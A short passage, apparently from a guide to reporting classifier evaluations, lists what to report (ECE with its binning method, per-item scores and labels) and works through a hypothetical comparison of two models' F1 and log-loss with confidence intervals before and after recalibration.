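- ECE, if reported at all, with the binning method and the range that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance
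- the score and true label of every item, if privacy allows, so that others can apply their own costs and prevalence

Suppose that models A and B reproduce their usual error rates on 200 items, half of them positive, and that their errors are unrelated. A's F1 would be 0.90 (interval 0.85 to 0.94) and B's would be 0.80 (0.73 to 0.85). Before recalibration, B's log-loss would be lower by 0.19, but the interval for that difference would run from −0.10 to 0.49. After recalibration, A's log-loss would be lower by 0.175 (0.06 to 0.29).
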